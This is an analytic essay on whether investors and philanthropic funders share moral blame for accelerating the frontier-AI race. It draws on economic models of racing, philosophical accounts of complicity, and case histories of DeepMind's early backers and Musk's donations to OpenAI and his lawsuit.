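# The moral responsibility of investors and philanthropic funders in the race to build advanced AI

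## Who pays for frontier AI, and when a funder is to blame

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Training takes enormous quantities of chips, data centres and electricity, and the labs have relied on other people's money to pay for them. Donors and venture firms supplied it early on, followed by the large cloud companies. The public could join in from November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Anthropic alone had raised about $141 billion before that sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus.

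Some of these funders believed that the technology could end in catastrophe, and a few funded it because they wanted cautious people to build it. Whether they share blame for speeding up the competition depends partly on economics, namely whether competition makes AI more dangerous and whether the money changes anything. It also depends partly on a long-standing question in moral philosophy about when one person is responsible for what another does.

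### How a race can lower spending on safety

In an AI race, each lab has reason to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because its rivals may finish first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how this happens in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Testing a model, studying its likely effects and delaying its release all use time and money that a lab could put into speed. Even a lab certain to finish first would do much of this work, since unsafe products drive away customers and attract lawsuits. But when rivals are close behind, speed is worth more, so the lab does less safety work. That improves its position and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. The labs finish in roughly the order in which they started, but with riskier systems, and each would have preferred that none of them had cut back.

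The argument rests on the assumption that being first brings an advantage. Askell and her co-authors concede that it often does not, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of their failures. Harms from AI fall more heavily on people outside the company, and a disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

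Competition can therefore improve some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it should raise spending on preventing many types of accident, because avoiding them wins customers, but that the labs neglect research into catastrophic risks. Similarly, in Tsoy's model (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, 2026), firms that build products on top of a language model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because others collect part of the gain.

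*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition among three labs affects the risk of catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when it chooses a speed, and it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of winning the commercial prize. Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would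 choose the racing speed. In the model, restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only part of the way, a result that bears directly on funders who back a careful lab.

Racing is not inevitable, even between firms that care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, both of which would lose everything in a disaster. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or show restraint. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

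Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence that the competitive pressure is real. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change: its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest safeguards would be very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to put in place alone.

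### Four kinds of funder

Funders differ in how much they can do about any of this once they have paid.

| Funder | Gives | Gets | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Money, with no claim to repayment | No shares; progress towards the donor's aims | The purpose of the gift, its renewal, occasionally a board seat |
| Early equity investor | Cash to a private company | Shares that may multiply in value | The terms of the deal, some votes, sometimes a board seat |
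| Strategic partner | Cash, and computing power or a sales channel | A stake, often a share of revenue, and a large customer | Contractual rights, and the supply of something the lab needs |
| Public shareholder | The price of a share | A tradable claim on future profits | A small vote, and the choice to sell |

Strategic partners have the most formal leverage. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and put the total investment in them at more than $20 billion by January 2025. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue, and what the FTC calls consultation, control and exclusivity rights. According to *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the labs also had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services. Part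 of the investment therefore returns to the investors as sales. All three partners also develop their own AI models, so they are funding competitors.

Public shareholders are at the other extreme. Anthropic has five classes of stock but sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share carries one vote, but chief executive Dario Amodei and six others together hold 50.1 percent of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). This limits the good or harm outside shareholders can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that quarterly pressure from investors crowds out slow safety work. Founders whom nobody can outvote can more easily resist that pressure.

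It also matters whether an investor buys shares from the company (the primary market) or from another shareholder (the secondary market), because the company receives money only from the first. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale alongside it. The trading that followed only moved money between investors. The categories also overlap, as when Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock that same week.

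### The conditions of blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, list five conditions: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Funders are moral agents, or groups of them, so a critic has to show that the funder contributed to something wrong, knew what she was contributing to or was culpably ignorant of it, and had a real alternative.

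The hardest question is what a funder must have known to be blamed. Philosophers disagree about how specific that knowledge must be. Some would blame an investor only if she foresaw the kind of harm that followed, such as a new lab pushing an older one to release models early. Others require only that she foresaw, or reasonably could have foreseen, that somebody might be harmed. Ignorance excuses her less when it is her own fault, as when she declines to read a lab's own account of the dangers before investing. On a strict view, she is culpable for that ignorance only if, when she skipped the reading, she knew it was wrong to do so. That standard would excuse a great many people, and its opponents object that anyone could escape blame by not thinking about whether skipping the reading was wrong.

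The condition that the funder had an alternative is easier to meet, since a funder can nearly always say no. The manager of an index fund is an exception, because they must hold whatever the index holds. The natural candidate for the wrong is exposing people to a grave risk without their consent, since no AI catastrophe has happened. Moral theories differ on the remaining condition, that the funder contributed to the wrong.

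### Two accounts of contribution

On one account, only the counterfactual effect of the money matters, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating this takes three steps, because money buys computing power, computing power speeds up research, and faster research alters the risk. For the second step, Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to research. If a lab gets ten percent more computing power for research, its progress at a given level of capability speeds up by about five percent, and doubling the pace takes four times as much computing power. The third step is much less certain, because one lab's speed also changes what its rivals do.

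The size of a contribution can also overstate how much difference the funder made. Another funder might have provided the money (the problem of replaceability), or the contribution may displace other money from the same source. Zinner notes that when Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, the financing that Anthropic could still request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

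Judging funders by the difference they make fits the common belief that people answer for what they change, and it gives credit to a funder whose money made things better. But the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), that single individuals rarely make a difference to the gravest harms of modern life, because many people produce them together. If people answer only for their own effects, nobody answers for these harms. The best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which Levine describes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. About 1,000 aircraft took part. Had 999 flown, just as many people would have died, so each crew member could truthfully say that he had made no difference.

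Kutz instead holds a person accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in it, regardless of how much difference she makes. Levine extends this to investors, arguing that someone who chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem even if she had no reason to know of its conduct. This is hard to accept, at least as a claim about blame, because it drops the requirement that she knew or had reason to know what the company was doing.

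The principle also fits some funders better than others. Kutz separately discusses facilitation, in which one person aids another's wrong without meaning to promote it. A safety-motivated funder, who pays a lab at least partly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, is usually a facilitator in this sense. It intends the lab to exist and do well, but regards the lab's part in the race as a drawback.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, uses authorisation to explain why someone should answer for a harm that would have happened anyway. He imagines a villain who collects donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than the job costs. No single gift was needed, and any one of them might go unspent, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that the villain solicits the money on a promise and each donor accepts that promise by paying, which makes the villain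 to some degree the donor's agent. The tie is stronger when the stakes are high and the agreement is formal. A share purchase agreement is highly formal, but it authorises a company only to build and sell AI. On this view, an investor answers for reckless haste only if haste was a foreseeable way of carrying out that aim.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tie complicity more closely to causation. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of that name, they describe it as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, since each is a full author of it, while someone who pardons it long afterwards is less than complicit. The threshold for complicity is low. In Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues' (2024) account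 of the theory, in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, a person is complicit if she contributes willingly and knows, or is culpably ignorant of, both her own role and the wider problem, even if she does not share the wrongdoer's aims.

Above that threshold complicity comes in degrees, which depend on how bad the wrong is and on three groups of factors:

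- **Responsibility:** how voluntary the contribution was, and how much the contributor knew about her role and about the wrongness of the main act.
- **Contribution:** how central it was, how close to the harm, whether she could reverse it, when it came, whether she helped to plan, and how responsive she was to the wrongdoer's plan.
- **Shared purpose:** how far her aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she held them, and whether they guided what she did.

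Being complicit in this sense is blameworthy only *pro tanto*, which means that it requires a justification but the person may have a good one. In a review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise*, Slim (2013) cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort and saved more than a thousand Jews.

An invented case shows how far the accounts can disagree. An investor named Dunn believes that the race among labs endangers the public, but she puts $5 million into a lab anyway. The lab wanted $500 million, but it receives offers of $700 million, including hers, and takes all of it. Chips are scarce that year, so the lab spends only what it would have spent without her, and her $5 million stays in the bank. If funders are responsible only for the difference their money makes, Dunn contributed nothing to the race. Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit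 because she paid knowingly and willingly and her money could have bought chips, but only to a low degree, since her part was marginal and she planned nothing.

Now suppose the lab is about to miss payroll, and Dunn provides the same $5 million on condition that it hire a safety team. The money saves the lab, every rival copies the team's methods, and the overall risk falls. On the difference account, Dunn now deserves credit. Under complicity theory, she still has to justify keeping a lab in the race, but she can do so.

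A lab could plausibly have idle money of this kind. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of its $141 billion when it filed its prospectus. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, and suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a customer that has cash in hand, so money can speed up a lab before the lab spends it.

### Blame, repair and legal liability

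Blaming a funder means judging her conduct. Whether she must help put things right, and whether a court can make her pay, are separate questions. Lima and Cha illustrate the difference with the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous car. The safety operator was chiefly to blame, while Uber, the company behind the car, took on the duty to remedy the consequences. The law also separates blame from payment through strict liability, under which a party must pay whether or not it was at fault.

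For shareholders the gap is usually in the other direction. Company law normally limits their loss to what they paid for their shares, however much they knew. *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, a later chapter of the same book (Kutz 2000), explains this partly by saying that legal rules must be more definite than moral ones, because citizens need to be able to predict when the state will punish them or make them pay. Criminal complicity is even less likely to apply. Lawyers disagree about whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know that she is helping, but on either view somebody must have committed a crime, and training a frontier model is not a crime.

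People can have a duty to repair a harm without being to blame for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose work Stanbury and colleagues draw on, held that people may have to help correct an injustice they did not cause. Levine takes a similar view of the Dresden crews. He would not accuse them individually of homicide, but he thinks they owed regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. A funder who made a reasonable decision might likewise have a duty afterwards, such as using her votes to press for caution. Investors who promise their gains to safety work are in effect offering repair in advance, a form of moral offsetting.

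### Whether there is a wrong at all

All of this assumes that the race is wrong, and many people who fund or build AI disagree. Some think that faster is better. They argue that if AI will cure diseases and raise living standards, delay also harms people, and that a country that slows down may lose the lead to a less scrupulous rival. The economic models do not refute this. The common rule in Gan's paper maximises what the labs stand to gain, and leaves out both the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. Under some assumptions, slowing down even adds danger. If all the risk comes from having capable models in use, at a constant rate, and none from training new ones, a slower pace only lengthens the exposure. But some of the people in charge have supported slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities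 so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

Others accept that the race is dangerous and conclude that a careful lab should lead it. Anthropic argues in its policy, in a passage PC Gamer quotes, that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safeguards. This hope has some support. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that laws in California and New York now require developers to publish such frameworks.

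A careful lab is also one more competitor, and in Gan's model, adding labs gives each of them more reason to hurry. But the model holds safety effort fixed, so it leaves out the influence by example that the argument relies on. The argument has to depend mostly on that influence, because Anthropic does not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that any slowdown must extend across the industry.

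If either position is right about a particular lab, that lab may do nothing wrong by building quickly, and a funder cannot be complicit where there is no wrongdoing. If both are mistaken, a funder who sincerely held one of them acted in ignorance, and her blame depends on how carefully she examined the claim before funding the lab.

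## DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Few investors thought this was possible, and some of those who did had heard about the idea from people who feared it. Two of DeepMind's best-known backers, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, said they invested because they were worried about AGI.

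### How the founders found their money

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected AI to start improving itself and quickly surpass human intelligence. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that the lecture was a pretext and that Hassabis had spent a year seeking an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who funded the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the risks of powerful AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, according to a profile in DT Next.

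Thiel did not share Yudkowsky's fear. At the previous year's summit, he had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

DeepMind first raised about £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter that draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, puts the investment at $2.3 million and says it bought Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, nearly half of DeepMind. The rest of the £2 million was hard to raise, though Mallaby slightly overstates the difficulty when he writes that "there was no other capital available". One angel investor, David Gammon, agreed to invest only after Hassabis and Suleyman had pitched the company to his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was in middle school.

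Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested later, through a fund that took part in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and, after meeting him in 2009, became convinced that AI was the most important problem he could work on. In a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrected the frequent description of him as one of the company's original funders.

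Musk also bought shares before the sale to Google. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* analyses UK company filings, which list 505,051 shares, about 3 percent of the total, in the name of Musk's trust. The filings do not show what he paid. Founders Fund still held 27 percent, more than any single founder. At the reported sale price of $600 million, Founders Fund's shares were worth about $164 million, Musk's about $18 million and Tallinn's perhaps $6 million.

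### Investing to watch, and investing to influence

Musk explained his reasons on CNBC in 2014. According to Fortune (2017), he said that AI could have "scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. He added that he was not after a profit but liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on".

Tallinn hoped to do more than observe. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he describes his general approach to AI companies: "I want to displace money that doesn't care". The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* adds that he also wanted a say in organisations that he feared might take too many risks.

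An investor who only wants to watch a lab needs access to it, and he does some good only if he can act on what he learns. Displacement works only if less careful investors are waiting to put in the same money. The careful investor then adds little to the lab's speed and contributes whatever influence he has as an owner. If no one else is waiting, his money makes the lab bigger than it would have been. DeepMind was close to that situation in 2010. Other investors had appeared by the time Tallinn invested, so his argument fits his own investment better than it would have fitted Thiel's.

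### What the stakes bought

Founders Fund had the most formal power. One of its partners, Luke Nosek, sat on DeepMind's board. But the founders always held a majority of the seats, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Pulse, so they could outvote him. Thiel also wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis talked him out of it, even though Thiel was supplying most of the money and had never invested outside the United States.

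Tallinn also became a director of DeepMind, according to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which gave him a good deal of access for a 1 percent stake. He could raise concerns with the people making the decisions, but he could not force them to agree. In April 2026, he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that he does not think he can make an AI company do something it does not want to do.

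The investors changed DeepMind's course, but apparently by accident. Musk boasted about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have prompted Google's interest in the company, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. By late 2012, Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream, and his Founders Fund broke a promise to put $10 million into a round that Hassabis hoped would raise $65 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll. The scare made him look again at an email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive whom Page had asked to assemble AI teams.

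A funder who withdraws from a lab may therefore push it towards a richer owner instead of slowing it down. It is less clear how much Thiel's decision contributed to DeepMind's sale. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold and did not need to sell. Both accounts can be true, since DeepMind did get the money in the end. On that reading, Hassabis sold because he was tired of raising money and wanted Google's computers, and Thiel's decision was only one of several causes.

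### The sale and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis rejected the offer because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid. According to the *Book review*, Musk probably could not have raised enough money without Thiel, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it made a credible promise of computing power.

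Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. The most important safeguard was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson learned of from a person familiar with the deal. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever created it. Hodson's source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel.

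When Hodson wrote in 2019, nobody had published the board members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so it was nearly impossible for outsiders to judge whether the board restrained anyone. According to the source, the agreement also covered only AGI itself, which did not yet exist, so it offered little protection against a race to build it.

DeepMind's health business is a more visible example of what happened to promises of independence. Suleyman set up a panel of outside experts to review its work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he was concerned that the panel was mostly for show. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as unusually open. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the unit, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said contracts would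 move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

In 2023 Google merged the rest of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. Hassabis had also sold DeepMind to Google on the understanding that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

None of the early investors had a vote on any of this, because they had exchanged their shares for cash and Google was the only shareholder left. An investor who buys a stake to influence a lab keeps that influence only while he owns the stake, and holders of 1 or 3 percent have little say over when they sell.

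### What they could have known

Before he invested, Thiel had heard the case that AI was dangerous and had said publicly that he feared a long wait for new technology more than a robot uprising. If he was wrong, he cannot claim that nobody warned him. Tallinn and Musk, however, believed the warning, so their defence has to be that they expected to do more good inside the company than outside it.

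A race would have been much harder to foresee. DeepMind had no serious rival in 2010, and a lab without rivals is not reckless to move fast. Hassabis's plan, as Tallinn described it to Hsu, was to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safe. An investor who believed in that plan would have expected the money to help avoid a race.

A sale to a large company was easier to predict. Venture investors normally get their money back when someone buys the company or it lists its shares. DeepMind needed more cash every year, and Hassabis had no product in mind that might earn investors a return. Its investors could have guessed that a technology giant might one day own it, and could have asked at the start for safeguards that would survive a sale.

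### Why scarce money weighs more

Early investors put in small sums by later standards. Not long after the acquisition, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff, more than a hundred times Thiel's first investment. But if funders are responsible for the difference their money makes, they bear more responsibility for each dollar that nobody else would have provided.

Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind's success would bring dangerous AI forward by 30 days, and that there was a 25 percent chance that someone else would have invested the $2.3 million if Thiel had not. His investment then accounts for an average of 22.5 days, or about ten days per million dollars. Suppose also that a later investor puts $1 billion into an established lab, which again brings dangerous AI forward by 30 days, but that there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would have invested the money if she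 had not. Her investment accounts for an average of three days, or about four minutes per million dollars.

DeepMind, however, was unlikely to succeed when the early investor funded it. If its chance of success in 2010 was only 1 percent, his figure falls to a little over two hours per million dollars, which is still about thirty times the later investor's. Her investment now speeds things up more in total, by three days compared with about five hours for his. Each early dollar has more effect because funding is scarce, but the early funder does not necessarily bear more of the blame.

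The importance of the 30 days is also easy to overstate. Money that DeepMind could not replace may have mattered less to the field as a whole. Google was already assembling AI teams when Eustace wrote to Hassabis, and Facebook was willing to pay more for the same people. Without Thiel's investment, some of DeepMind's researchers might have joined one of those companies a little later and done similar work. Thiel's effect on the field therefore depends largely on whether DeepMind brought together people and ideas that would otherwise have stayed apart, which is hard to establish even now.

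It was also not clear in 2010 that the effect would be harmful. Tallinn told Hsu that someone working on AI risk can be far surer of having an impact than of whether the impact will be good or bad. If an investor reasonably thought that a careful DeepMind was as likely to reduce the danger as to increase it, the expected harm from his money was close to zero, however scarce the money was. But scarcity made the effect of an early investment larger, whether good or bad, so an early funder had a strong reason to find out what sort of lab he was creating and to settle the terms while the founders still needed him. Thiel's firm was in the best position to do this, but Thiel wanted AGI sooner.

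### A reason to found OpenAI

Hassabis's plan depended on having no close competitor, and the sale helped create one. Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind turned down his bid, which he had presented as a way to safeguard the company for humanity. He had also reacted badly to Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people.

DeepMind nevertheless invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Both heard DeepMind's plans there and later helped start OpenAI, where Musk was an early donor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him by using what they heard to start a competitor.

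Tallinn thinks the arrival of OpenAI, and later of other labs, defeated Hassabis's plan. Talent and ideas moved between the companies, none of them could build a long lead, and any that stopped to work on safety would drop out of the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was coming anyway, which would make the first investors' part in it small. The *Book review* questions this, citing a good deal of evidence from Mallaby's own account that Musk and Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, set off the race.

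Musk's motives are disputed too. He has often said that he fears a large corporation controlling AI, while Mallaby suggests that Musk wanted nobody to build it if he could not. Either way, OpenAI's founders publicly justified a second lab by arguing that Google now owned the first and should not be the one to reach AGI.

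## Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI and his lawsuit

Sam Altman proposed the lab that became OpenAI to Musk in May 2015. In an email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his suggestion of a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would earn something like startup pay.

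Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million over five years. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business. If he is right, he may look more like a victim of what OpenAI became than someone who shares the blame for it.

### What he promised and what he paid

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Greg Brockman, now its president, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, sets out the facts neither side disputes. The founders said OpenAI would seek to make its technology open source, that nobody would run it for private gain, and that safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk became co-chair with Altman, so he helped plan the lab as well as pay for it.

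OpenAI announced its founding with a pledge of $1 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), the nonprofit said that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion himself. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), the law professors Murray and Andhov describe the $1 billion as a joint pledge by Musk and other entrepreneurs. The two accounts are compatible because, as Fortune (2024) reported, Musk had proposed the figure in an email and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

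He paid less than 4 percent of it, or about $37.7 million. About $25 million came in quarterly gifts of $5 million, the last in May 2017, and $12.7 million covered rent for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Musk's 2024 complaint put the total at $44.6 million, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI said that year that he had given just under $45 million. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the payment records in evidence and Musk accepted it under oath. The ruling does not explain the difference of more than $6 million. In 2023, Musk wrote on X that he had given about $100 million, which was wrong.

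Musk's money mattered most at the beginning. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash. Altman testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash" when Musk's quarterly donations stopped (The Verge Today, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). Reid Hoffman covered the shortfall. By 2018 other donors could replace Musk, though not easily. OpenAI raised just under $50 million that year, half its target, from donors who included Hoffman, Amazon's cloud business and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

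### Two bids for control

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would cost far more than donors would give. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline and emails showing that Musk agreed. He had doubted the nonprofit structure before the launch, writing in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In September 2017 he registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, as a possible new structure for OpenAI.

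The founders then disagreed over who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. Under one proposal he would have appointed four of twelve directors, while the other three founders got one seat each. He testified that he expected his majority to shrink quickly as investors joined. The others rejected his terms, and on 20 September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Otherwise, he said, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

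Early in 2018 Musk tried again, proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. The others turned that down too. He told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. OpenAI says he also told them that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He left the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent.

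### The claims

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, after OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and Microsoft had invested billions in it. Under American law, traditionally only a state's attorney general could enforce the purpose of a charitable gift. Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, told Fortune that donors' suits to recover or redirect their money all fail.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charitable trust claim proceed, holding that California law now allows a donor to enforce a charitable trust he created. OpenAI objected that Musk had given through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsor such as Fidelity legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. She answered that barring such donors would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

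In January 2026 she decided which claims could go to trial:

| Claim | Against | What Musk had to prove | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | He gave for a specific charitable purpose and they abandoned it | Survived |
| Constructive fraud | The same | They owed him a duty of trust and breached it by concealment | Survived |
| Fraud | The same | They knowingly misled him and he reasonably relied on it | Survived |
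| Unjust enrichment | The same | They unjustly kept a benefit that came from him | Survived |
| Aiding a breach of duty | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | It took a benefit directly from him | Failed |
| Interference with a contract | Microsoft | It deliberately disrupted a contract it knew about | Failed |

A claim that survives this stage has not succeeded. The judge found only that a reasonable jury could decide it either way.

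### Whether the gifts had conditions

Musk said in his deposition that he donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, but he had no written contract. When the judge asked why he had given tens of millions without one, his lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations had no conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported.

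The legal question was whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. A gift can create one if it is made for a specific purpose, even one the charity already pursues, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. In March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

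Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Altman told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman sent word that he wanted to continue with it. In November Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit company, and that if they committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that the notes concern a particular demand, which nobody accepted, that Musk get two more board seats and the others promise not to quit. This explains the notes better than it explains the reassurances. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

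Musk also received warnings about the for-profit arm. Altman sent him its terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but when the press reported the news, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The judge saw no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the cap on investors' profits was, or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

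### The case against Microsoft

To hold Microsoft liable, Musk had to prove that it actually knew of the alleged breach; a vague suspicion was not enough. He relied heavily on a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in writing that their agreements broke no obligation to anyone else.

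The judge thought the evidence was strong enough for a jury. The legal test is stricter than Lepora and Goodin's. Under their test, Microsoft could be complicit through culpable ignorance, for example if Scott asked the right question and nobody at the company tried to answer it.

### The verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk sought as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it, and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

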